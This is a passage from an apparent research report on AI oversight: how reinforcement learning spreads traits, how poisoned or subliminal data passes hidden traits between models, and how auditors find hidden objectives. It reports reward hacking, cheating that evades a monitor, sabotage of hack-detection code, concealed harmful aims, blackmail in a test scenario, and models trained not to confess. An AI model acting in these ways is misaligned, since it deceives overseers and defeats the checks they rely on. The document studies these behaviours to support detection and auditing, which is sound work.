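A trait therefore changes fastest when half of the outputs have it, and slowly when it is very rare or nearly universal. Training multiplies the trait's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^G, where G is the gap added up over training. A gap of 0.1 that lasts for 30 units of training gives G = 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. A trait that starts in 1% of outputs then goes from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of about 20 to 99, or 17% of outputs.

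| Starting rate | After a cumulative gap of 3 | After a cumulative gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% |

The reward is the same in every row, so differences within a column come entirely from the starting rate. A test of 1,000 replies before training would miss a trait that appears in 0.01% of them about nine times in ten, yet a large enough gap could raise that trait's rate to nearly 4%.

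### Where the starting rate comes from

Reward cannot reinforce a trait that never appears during training, however highly the trait would score. Earlier training data and the prompts used during reinforcement learning determine which traits appear and how often. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that exploration determines which motivations a reward function evaluates.

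Developers sometimes have to teach a model a trait before a reward can strengthen it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Beam, a language model with downloadable weights, to decline factual questions when it didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the model was more than 50% likely to be right. But the model hardly ever declined, so the reward had few refusals to strengthen. Reflection AI therefore fine-tuned the model on examples, about two thirds of which were refusals to guess. The company then chose questions on which the model's attempts earned different scores, because the model learns nothing from a question when all its attempts earn the same score.

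Whether a trait "never appears" also depends on how one describes it. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It will produce the whole solution about six times in a million attempts, which in practice may mean never. If training on shorter problems raises the rate for each step to 90%, the full solution appears 35% of the time and looks like a new strategy, although the model could already carry out every step.

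In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a controlled test of whether reinforcement learning builds new procedures or only reweights old ones. They pretrained a small transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what it had seen, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The transformer then solved problems held out from training. This kind of result limits what overseers can infer from not finding a trait before reinforcement learning, because they may have looked for the finished strategy and missed its parts.

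### Measuring the reward gap

An overseer can estimate g before reinforcement learning starts by collecting the model's outputs, scoring them with the planned reward, and comparing the scores of those with and without the trait. The comparison has to be made within each task, because pooling tasks can give a misleading result. Suppose a model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers to an easy task and 20% of its answers to a hard one. Easy answers average a reward of 0.9 and hard ones 0.3, with or without bullet points. If both tasks are equally common, answers with bullet points average 0.78 overall and the others 0.42, even though the gap within each task is zero. OpenAI avoided this error in its goblin audit by comparing outputs for the same task.

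The equation uses only the average scores, whatever produces them, so it would predict more goblins even if OpenAI's reward had been favouring playfulness rather than goblins themselves. Philosophers of biology call this selection *of* a trait without selection *for* it. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the number of goblins, but it does for correcting the reward. A simple way to test for it is to replace the goblins in some outputs with another image, leave everything else alone and score the outputs again.

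When training Beam, Reflection AI first used a five-level reward that ranked confident correct answers above hedged correct ones, and hedged mistakes above confident ones. The scoring program judged confidence by an answer's wording, and the model learned to exploit this. The developers had wanted to select for knowing when to answer, but the reward partly selected for phrasing. They switched to the three-level reward and tightened the scoring instructions.

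A measured gap also covers only the traits that someone thought to count. Consider a coding model that solves tasks honestly in 90% of its attempts, cheats in a way a monitor can detect in 9.9%, and cheats undetectably in 0.1%. Suppose honest attempts earn 0.5 on average because some fail, detected cheating earns 0, and undetected cheating earns 1. After ten units of training under the simple equation, detected cheating falls to 0.06% and undetected cheating rises to 14%. Training would look very successful in the monitor's data, even though total cheating rose from 10% to about 14%. These numbers are invented, but overseers should expect the pattern whenever the reward penalizes only behavior that a monitor can detect.

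### How well such predictions work

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for the training pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, developed the framework with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety group Redwood Research, and they verified it empirically across training pipelines and models. They want measurements to provide common ground for testing the qualitative arguments that dominate this subject. That would help oversight a good deal, because two people who disagree about whether a reward encourages flattery can each give a plausible argument at present, and measuring the pressure would let them check those arguments.

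Reflection AI has published figures for a related equation. Its training method, which is a common one, has the model write several answers to the same task and compares each with the group's average. A behaviour present in a fraction p of the answers gets a push in proportion to p, because the model has to produce it before training can reinforce it. The alternatives get a push in proportion to 1 − p. Combining the two, the trait's log-odds L change at the rate

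dL/dt = 2kgp(1 − p),

where k is a constant for the training recipe and g is now measured in standard deviations of the reward within a group. In the simple equation, dL/dt is just g. The extra factor makes a rare trait's start much slower. With a constant gap, the simple equation implies that a trait takes about twice as long to go from 1% to 17% as from 17% to 50%. Under Reflection AI's equation the first stretch takes nearly 13 times as long as the second. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, explores "rich-get-richer dynamics" in which a model's starting point shapes what reinforcement learning does to it.

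Reflection AI fitted k on a single completed run and measured everything else before training, using a few dozen groups of scored answers. It then applied the same approach to the reward itself, which should rise faster when answers to the same task earn more varied scores. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in each part of the reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, which explains about 62% of the variance. A simpler prediction, based on the model's best score across several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46 and explained about 21%.

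These are good results for a method that needs so little compute, but they concern gains in reward, and all the runs came from one company. Reflection AI reports that the equation also correctly predicted whether a change of reward would make individual misbehaviours more or less common. The company used these predictions to reduce formulaic answers and unnecessary formatting. Those traits are easy for a program to detect, and the method has not yet been shown to work as well for traits such as willingness to deceive.

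The equation can also miss traits that spread from one kind of task to another. Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. Afterwards it also asked needless questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection AI had to add penalties to stop it. An overseer who measured the reward gap only in ordinary conversations would have had no reason to expect this.

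### Motives that earn the same reward

To predict what a model will do in situations that training never covered, safety researchers often ask which motivations training would favour. One widely discussed approach, the behavioral selection model, treats a model's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations in the network that influence what it does. It assumes that a pattern gains influence when the behaviour it leads to causes training to strengthen it. A motivation, in this sense, is a pattern that pushes towards actions expected to bring about some result, whether or not it involves feelings.

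The model uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Take a coding system whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a quality score from another AI model. Arrows run from the system's actions to the tests and the quality score, from both of those to the reward, and from the reward to how much influence a pattern has once training ends. A developer can predict a pattern's influence by working out which actions it would produce and following the arrows from them. If one of the tests is faulty, a pattern that aims at correct code will fail it and earn less reward than a pattern that aims at passing every test, so the reward selects against what the developer intended.

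Several very different traits can earn the same reward in training. A system might seek reward for its own sake. It might have a long-term goal and seek reward because doing well in training preserves its influence. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow habits that together happen to score highly. All three could write the same program in training and behave very differently afterwards. Because they earn the same reward, selection doesn't change their relative odds.

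This is why the behavioral selection model also needs priors, which cover everything besides reward that makes one pattern likelier than another. One source is what the model learned in pretraining. Other sources are more speculative. Training may favour motivations that take fewer weights to represent or less reasoning to act on, and long-term goals may be likelier because there are more of them than ways of seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis partly because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means. These arguments favour different motivations, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves, so the graph is more useful for ruling out motivations than for choosing among the rest.

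The variety of training tasks may also matter. In *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very unlikely. Intuitively, reward-seeking has an advantage over narrower habits because it is a general strategy that every task can reinforce. A comment on the post points out that this works only if learning on one task transfers to the others.

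Tests on real models have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that fine-tunes a model on invented documents about what its grader likes and what another authority, such as its users, likes. They ran it on checkpoints from different stages of reinforcement learning to see whose wishes the model came to favour. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not reproduce the shift towards the grader's wishes. Olmo 3 differs from the original models in its data, its rewards and probably much else, so the result doesn't show which component mattered, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking wherever developers use it.

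### What a sequence of rewards teaches

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in a setting simple enough to vary systematically. They trained small networks to move through mazes of 8 × 8 squares towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and each move that didn't reach it incurred a penalty of 0.1. They trained 12 networks on one goal each and another 96 on one goal followed by a second. They then put each of the 108 networks in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

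The reward didn't specify how to choose between two objects, but the networks chose fairly consistently. Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each network, and these scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate them. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Since a red cross is always both red and a cross, the reward couldn't have caused that preference. Brown and Young attribute it to the inductive bias of convolutional networks, which earlier research had also found to favour shape.

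The first goal also still affected the networks' choices after they were trained on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the networks valued the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients, which represents a network's preferences by a few numbers and simulates how training for reward would change them. They found that each stage of training acts roughly like a projection, moving the numbers by the shortest route to values that satisfy the new goal.

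A simplified calculation shows how this makes the order of training matter. In it, each colour and shape has a value that starts at zero, and a network reliably pursues a goal once the values of the goal's colour and shape add up to 1.

| Stage | Cross | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a blue cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After further training on a red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

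The cross is already worth 0.5 when the second stage starts, so the cross and red share only the remaining 0.5. The network ends up valuing blue more than red. An overseer who looked only at the most recent rewards, which were all for red, would expect it to value red more.

Brown and Young's method predicted preferences with high accuracy, including for types of training sequence that they had not used to fit it. To test it, they trained more networks in mazes with distracting objects, bringing the total to 298. Applying the method to a chatbot would be much harder than applying it to coloured shapes, because nobody can list a chatbot's relevant features in advance. But the maze results show that networks with different training histories can learn different things from the same reward.

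### The same cheating under a different prompt

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) provides striking evidence that context matters. It studies reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, gave a pretrained model knowledge of some ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through extra training documents or through the prompt. One trick was to end a program early with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were open to such tricks.

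The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had directly encouraged. When asked about its goals, it reasoned 50% of the time about hiding harmful aims behind a cooperative answer. When given code for detecting reward hacking to work on, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when carrying out longer tasks by itself.

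MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the prompt used during reinforcement learning to present reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Since the reward had the same flaw in both conditions, the difference must come from the prompt. A likely explanation is that a model with permission to cheat is still following its instructions, so it doesn't learn to be the sort of system that breaks rules.

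The selection equation explains why cheating became nearly universal once the model knew how to do it, but the gap measured for cheating isn't enough to predict the sabotage, because it would be much the same under either prompt. An overseer would also have to know which other traits training strengthens along with cheating, and that depends on the prompt. The study doesn't show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers deliberately supplied the tricks and chose environments where they worked.

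The effect of a flawed reward also depends on which weights it changes. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to spot cheating during training and directed what the model learned from those attempts into a separate set of weights. Removing these weights afterwards could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect, while the model kept what it had learned about the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

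### Whether to watch the reward first

The case for watching the reward first is strongest just before a long run of reinforcement learning. An overseer can score a few hundred outputs in an afternoon, and gaps in score between outputs with and without a trait may reveal that the trait is about to spread while it is still too rare for ordinary tests to detect. Because the reward applies the same pressure throughout training, even a small gap can have a large effect. That effect can also be desirable, and OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as honesty and openness to correction.

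The objection is that a reward gap predicts little on its own. Priors and context determine which traits are available, which of several equally rewarded motives a model ends up with, and what else it learns along with the rewarded behaviour. For example, Reflection AI rewrote the reasoning in Beam's fine-tuning examples to be shorter and less formulaic. The version trained on the rewritten examples scored no better on conversation quality at first, but its scores rose much faster under an identical reinforcement learning recipe. The new data had changed the effect of the reward, which could not be seen from the starting scores.

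This objection is a good reason not to study the reward alone, but the data or the prompt isn't always a better place to start. If a trait already appears in a few per cent of outputs and the question is whether it will spread, the reward gap is probably the most informative measurement. If the trait is absent, or if the worry is about motives that would all earn the same score, even a perfect audit of the reward won't help much, and the overseer will learn more from the earlier training data and the prompts. A sensible audit would record each trait's starting rate and reward gap under the prompts the developer plans to use in training, and repeat both measurements as the model changes. Reflection AI did something similar with its human ratings, collecting new ones on the latest versions of Beam every two weeks, because a model can learn to earn reward in ways that didn't appear in its earlier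 outputs.

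## Whether inspecting a component reveals the fault

An overseer can inspect the right component and still miss the fault. Most people who read a system prompt would notice an instruction to flatter users, but training examples that look harmless can teach a model to misbehave. A fault's visibility is the chance that inspecting the faulty component will reveal it.

### The value of an inspection

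Let p be the chance that the fault lies in a component, v its visibility there, L the loss avoided by finding it, and c the cost of looking. The expected value of the inspection is

V = p × v × L − c.

All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Training data | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fault is there, p | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Visibility, v | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the inspection finds it, p × v | 0.06 | 0.15 |
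| Loss avoided, L | 100 | 100 |
| Cost, c | 2 | 2 |
| Value, V | 4 | 13 |

The data is twice as likely as the reward signal to contain the fault, but inspecting the reward signal is worth more than three times as much. If both cost the same to inspect, the data would come first only if its visibility rose above 0.25.

Visibility also determines how much an overseer learns from finding nothing. After a fruitless inspection, the chance that the fault lies in the component falls from p to

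p(1 − v) / (1 − pv).

The figure falls from 30% to 18% for the reward signal but only from 60% to 57% for the data, so a developer who has read the data and found nothing wrong has learned very little.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which waste an overseer's time. And v depends on the method of inspection as well as the component. A program that compares weights may easily find a fault that no reader of the data would notice.

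### Data that carries a trait without showing it

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has nothing to do with that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect and published their results in *Nature* in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Give a model a system prompt such as "You love owls". This model is the teacher.
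2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers.
3. Remove any output that refers to owls, openly or subtly.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on what remains.

One student model learns from numbers that a teacher model wrote under a prompt favoring owls, and a second learns from numbers the same teacher wrote without that prompt. According to Anthropic, the first student shows a stronger preference for owls than either the second student or the original model. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

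A hypothetical model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Its numerical output is a + b, its preference for owls is b, and both weights start at zero. The owl-loving teacher has a = 0 and b = 1, so it outputs 1. Training the student to match that output raises both weights equally, because they affect the output equally, until a = b = 0.5. The student therefore acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls from a single number.

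*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) gives the general result that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The shared start matters because if the student's liking for owls were b − a instead of b, it would match the teacher's number just as well, but its liking for owls would stay at zero.

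A person reading the numbers would see nothing unusual, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* concludes that standard audits of the data would miss the signal. But the trait must be in the student's weights, since it appears in the student's answers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* located it in two open-source models. The teacher's system prompt had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed pattern, known as a steering vector, to the network's internal activity, and fine-tuning taught the student a similar vector. Inspecting the weights may therefore reveal a fault that is practically invisible in the data.

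### Traits that survive a filter

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers do it routinely. They often filter the outputs first to remove unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, investigated why this often works poorly. ("SFT" is supervised fine-tuning, the kind that uses example answers.)

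The experiments trained Gemini 3 Flash, before any fine-tuning, on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. The answers came either from a newer Gemini model or from the original Olmo data, which two unrelated models had written. The model trained on Gemini's answers doubted that the year was 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, while the one trained on the Olmo answers mostly did neither. The prompts were the same, so the difference must have come from the answers.

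Google DeepMind then picked out the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date, and changed only those or only the rest.

| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Doubts about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini | Yes |

The filter had found the right examples, since replacing their answers removed the trait. But dropping them had almost no effect, probably because the remaining answers carried a milder form of the trait, and the student extended it to dates when no examples about dates contradicted it. The blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts. An overseer who read those examples, deleted them and looked no further would have wrongly thought the data was clean.

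Subliminal learning in the strict sense can't explain how the traits passed between the two Gemini models, because the models started from different weights. Google DeepMind doesn't know which features of the data carry the traits. The third trait it studied, a model's expressing distress when repeatedly told it was wrong, depended more on the prompts than on which model had answered them.

In another experiment, reported in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher that favoured gambles and sometimes rationalised its choices. One of the three datasets contained only dilemmas in which the rules allowed either option, so even a careful reader could not have found a violation in it. Students trained on the teacher's answers still learned to rationalise breaking rules, and Koghuashvili confirmed the transfer in three different models.

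But traits don't always pass to the student. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 76 pairs of questions. It scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched controls. American models trained on its outputs became better at financial reasoning but no more censored. The study comes from a company that promotes the resulting models and therefore has an interest in this finding. Conmy, however, found in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* that distillation can pass on political censorship. The results may differ because the studies used different students or training prompts. Together, they give overseers a reason to test the student whatever the data looks like.

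### Narrow examples with wide effects

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of example. In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Someone reading the training data could have spotted the insecure code, but would have found it much harder to predict the hostile answers.

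Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, describe a case in which even testing the suspect examples by training on them alone would have been misleading. They fine-tuned an open-weight model on examples of reward hacking, each with a prompt saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much as it had before training. They then trained it on a mixture of 20% reward-hacking examples and 80% clean examples with an ordinary prompt. Misaligned answers rose to 16% with the grading-script prompt but didn't increase with an ordinary prompt.

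Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression in which the strength of a trait is the sum of t, the task's contribution, and s, the special prompt's contribution. In the bad examples, the task and the prompt always occur together, so the data requires only that t + s = 1. Training tends to attribute the trait to the task, which leaves s small. Adding clean examples, which have the task without the prompt or the trait, forces t to zero and s up to 1. The prompt by itself then brings out the trait, even on other tasks.

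An overseer who audited either dataset separately would have found little to worry about. The experiments used small models and purpose-built data, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary training. But developers combine datasets from many sources, and checking each source before mixing can't rule it out.

### Recovering a hidden trait

Other methods look for the trait without relying on a reader. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to recover traits from Phantom Transfer, a collection with a poisoned and a clean version of each dataset. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written article about the work, gives further details. For the poisoned versions, a teacher model told to favour Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom answered ordinary requests. Filters removed open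 references to the favourite, but student models trained on the answers still picked up the preference.

Rosser and colleagues' method, GradDiff, can identify the trait without being given a description of it in advance. For the four datasets, it produced labels about US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling. An overseer given those labels would have a good idea of what to test for.

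The team also tried to find the documents that mattered most. It replaced 1% of the poisoned documents with clean versions, retrained the student, and counted how often the student mentioned the favourite.

| How the documents were chosen | Mention rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model reading them | 54% |
| By MAGIC, an attribution method | 37% |
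| By SwapMagic, the team's new method | 31% |

The language model did only a little better than chance, which fits the idea that reading reveals little here. The two calculations that estimate how documents affect training did much better. But according to Barlark, the team calls Phantom Transfer an unrealistically favourable test, found the methods slow and expensive, and got negative results when it first tried more realistic settings. Knowing which half of the data is clean is also an advantage few real overseers would have.

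*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* works from weights instead. One teacher writes several datasets on different subjects, and each is used to fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model. Each copy's weights change partly because of its subject and partly because of the teacher's trait, so the method averages the updates to isolate what they share. If the changes due to subject were unrelated, averaging 16 updates would shrink them to a quarter of their typical size and leave the trait's effect at full strength. Anything else the datasets share, such as the teacher's style, could also remain in the average, so an overseer would still have to find out what the averaged update does.

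### An audit with and without training data

Two experiments tested how much different kinds of access help an investigator. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers gave a model a hidden aim and four other teams tried to discover it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the AI systems that rate a chatbot's answers during training.

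Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model exploited the other five too, which was good evidence that it had a general aim and not just 47 separate habits. Further training taught it never to admit why it behaved this way.

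Four teams examined the model with different levels of access. Three had a sample of its training data, and all three correctly explained the behaviour and listed the errors. The fourth had no access to the data and failed. The decisive step for the successful teams was finding the few documents about reward models. They could then read the list of errors or prompt the model for everything it had learned on the subject.

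The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into patterns that are easier to interpret, and followed a suspicious pattern to the documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the data by meaning, using the same prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", worked equally well. The secret the team found by examining the network was also written in plain English in the data.

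The autoencoder did better when the investigation started from an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate. A search of the data for similar text returned only other recipes. The autoencoder found that some patterns active while the model wrote the recipe were about errors in reward models, and switching these on and off changed whether the model added chocolate. An autoencoder is therefore useful when an overseer has seen an odd behaviour but doesn't know what to search for.

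Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and rightly points out that a real fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it. The teams' access to the model also varied, so lack of data may not be the only reason the fourth team failed.

### Tools for outputs and tools for weights

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess, using one of two methods.

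The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and change its system prompt, and the researchers added different tools to see which helped. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
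| Continuing raw text, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. The five white-box tools, which read or change the model's internal activity, helped mainly with easier targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations.

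Some large successes don't show up in the averages. Sheshadri and colleagues report that one white-box tool, which describes internal activity in words, raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models. An overseer with enough time would do well to try both white-box and black-box tools.

The weights may also contain evidence that the low scores for white-box tools don't reflect. When the team judged each tool's output on its own, it often found clues that the agent had failed to use. Agents tried a useful tool only a few times, followed false leads or saw the behaviour without recognising it as the planted one. Visibility (v) is therefore the probability that an inspection turns up evidence, multiplied by the probability that the inspector recognises that evidence. If a tool turns up evidence in 80% of cases and the agent recognises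 it in 40% of those, v is 0.32.

### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Training data made the difference in Anthropic's game, but none of AuditBench's 13 tool sets gave the agent any. Although the game seems to support looking inside the system and AuditBench seems to support examining its outputs, AuditBench only compared outputs with internal activity. It did not test whether training data would have been more useful than either.

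Inspecting the data would probably have helped a great deal. Half of the 6,000 conversations used to teach each behaviour demonstrated it, so ten picked at random would include at least one demonstration more than 99.9% of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues released the data, so others can run this test. Most overseers would face a harder test, because real training data seldom has such a high proportion of bad examples.

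The best black-box tools may also have worked partly by recovering training material. One model was trained to praise researchers from Anthropic but behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had it write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote messages as Anthropic employees, because its training conversations had contained such users. The agent sent these messages back, and the model responded with praise. Raw text continuation succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, but helped much less with those trained on conversations. In both experiments, investigators did well when they could see something close to what the model had learned from.

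The investigators also differed. Anthropic's teams were researchers who could follow a clue from a network's activity to a document, while AuditBench used a fairly small AI model that often used its tools poorly. A stronger model might change the ranking.

### Methods from November 2026

Investigators often need to know roughly what they are looking for. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, in which teams tried to find the compromised model in a pair, concluded that effective audits of language models require some hint about the fault. Two methods published in November 2026 reduce this need.

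Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. They fine-tune a small fraction of the adjustable weights on blatant examples, on the theory that a model that already has the behaviour will pick it up with fewer weights. The measure is

R = (score after training a fraction of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

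If a model scores 3.2 for the behaviour when 5% of the weights are trained and 5 when all of them are, R is 0.64.

That was in fact the value for Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. At the same fraction, R was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs. A large search for revealing prompts had found neither behavior in the model. Safety training may have made these two behaviors harder to teach, which would exaggerate the contrast. A comparison of seven AuditBench models with the original Qwen3-14B avoids this problem because both sides were trained on the same examples, and it still distinguished the seven models from the original.

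An overseer using limited fine-tuning must guess the behaviour but not the circumstances that trigger it. In a smaller experiment, models misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish these models from normal ones, but limited fine-tuning succeeded. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. The test also works only when the number of weights trained is within a certain range, because training too many makes every model learn the behaviour.

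The second method trains the model to report on itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant but is trained only to answer questions about the assistant accurately. The tests covered flattery, lies, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a random case of misbehaviour above a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

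| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer sharing the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Decoding the assistant's internal activity into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two outside models given the observer's training | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The paper compares the first and last rows to argue that access to the weights improves oversight. That gap probably overstates the benefit, because the two trained outsiders did worse than the outside model that only read the conversation. The gap between 0.907 and 0.828 is a better guide, though those two models also differ in ways other than access. When the methods reasoned before answering, the observer only roughly matched the outside reader.

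## Whether the component that explains a behaviour is the best one to change

The best component to change when a learned system has a fault may have had little to do with causing it, just as a painkiller can stop a headache that came from lack of sleep. It may also be too late to change the component that explains the fault, as it is with the pretraining text once pretraining is over.

### What makes a good intervention point

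An intervention point is anything a developer could change to alter a behaviour. Six things make one better than another:

- Size of effect: how much the change reduces the fault.
- Reach: how many situations it works in, including ones nobody tested.
- Side effects: what else it changes.
- Durability: whether it survives further training, hostile prompts and new versions of the model.
- Cost: how much labour, computation and delay it involves.
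- Availability: whether the developer can still make the change after training.

How easy a change is to make, how widely it applies and how long it lasts don't measure how well a component explains the fault, and they often conflict. A line in the system prompt takes almost no work to add and works on a finished model, but it has no effect when someone runs the same weights with another prompt. New pretraining data could have a wider and more lasting effect, but only on the next model.

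### Editing facts where the model does not store them

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact shows which weights to edit, as some researchers had assumed. They located 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, had learned. Their method was causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds random noise to the numbers representing the prompt's subject. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise on "Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The tracing effect of a few neighbouring layers is the fraction of the lost probability that restoring their original activity recovers.

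The team then used ROME, which edits the weights in one layer, to replace the true answer with a false one. They tried this at nine layers and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

Contrary to expectation, the size of a layer's tracing effect was a poor predictor of how well edits to that layer worked. The correlation between the two was close to zero in most layers and −0.13 in layer 6, ROME's usual target. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

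These percentages are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's poor score. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, with four editing methods, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. The high scores alone also show that a developer could edit a fact in almost any layer, including those where tracing had not located it.

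Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that other layers have built up. In Waters's terms, the layers that carry a fact are actual difference makers, and many of the others are potential ones. Tracing finds the actual ones, but editing either kind can work. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so other kinds of behaviour may be harder to change, wherever the edit is made.

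Researchers have also treated a successful edit as evidence of where a behaviour resides. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method chose the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones, then added a fixed pattern to their activity. Applying this simple edit to the chosen heads worked much better than applying it to random ones.

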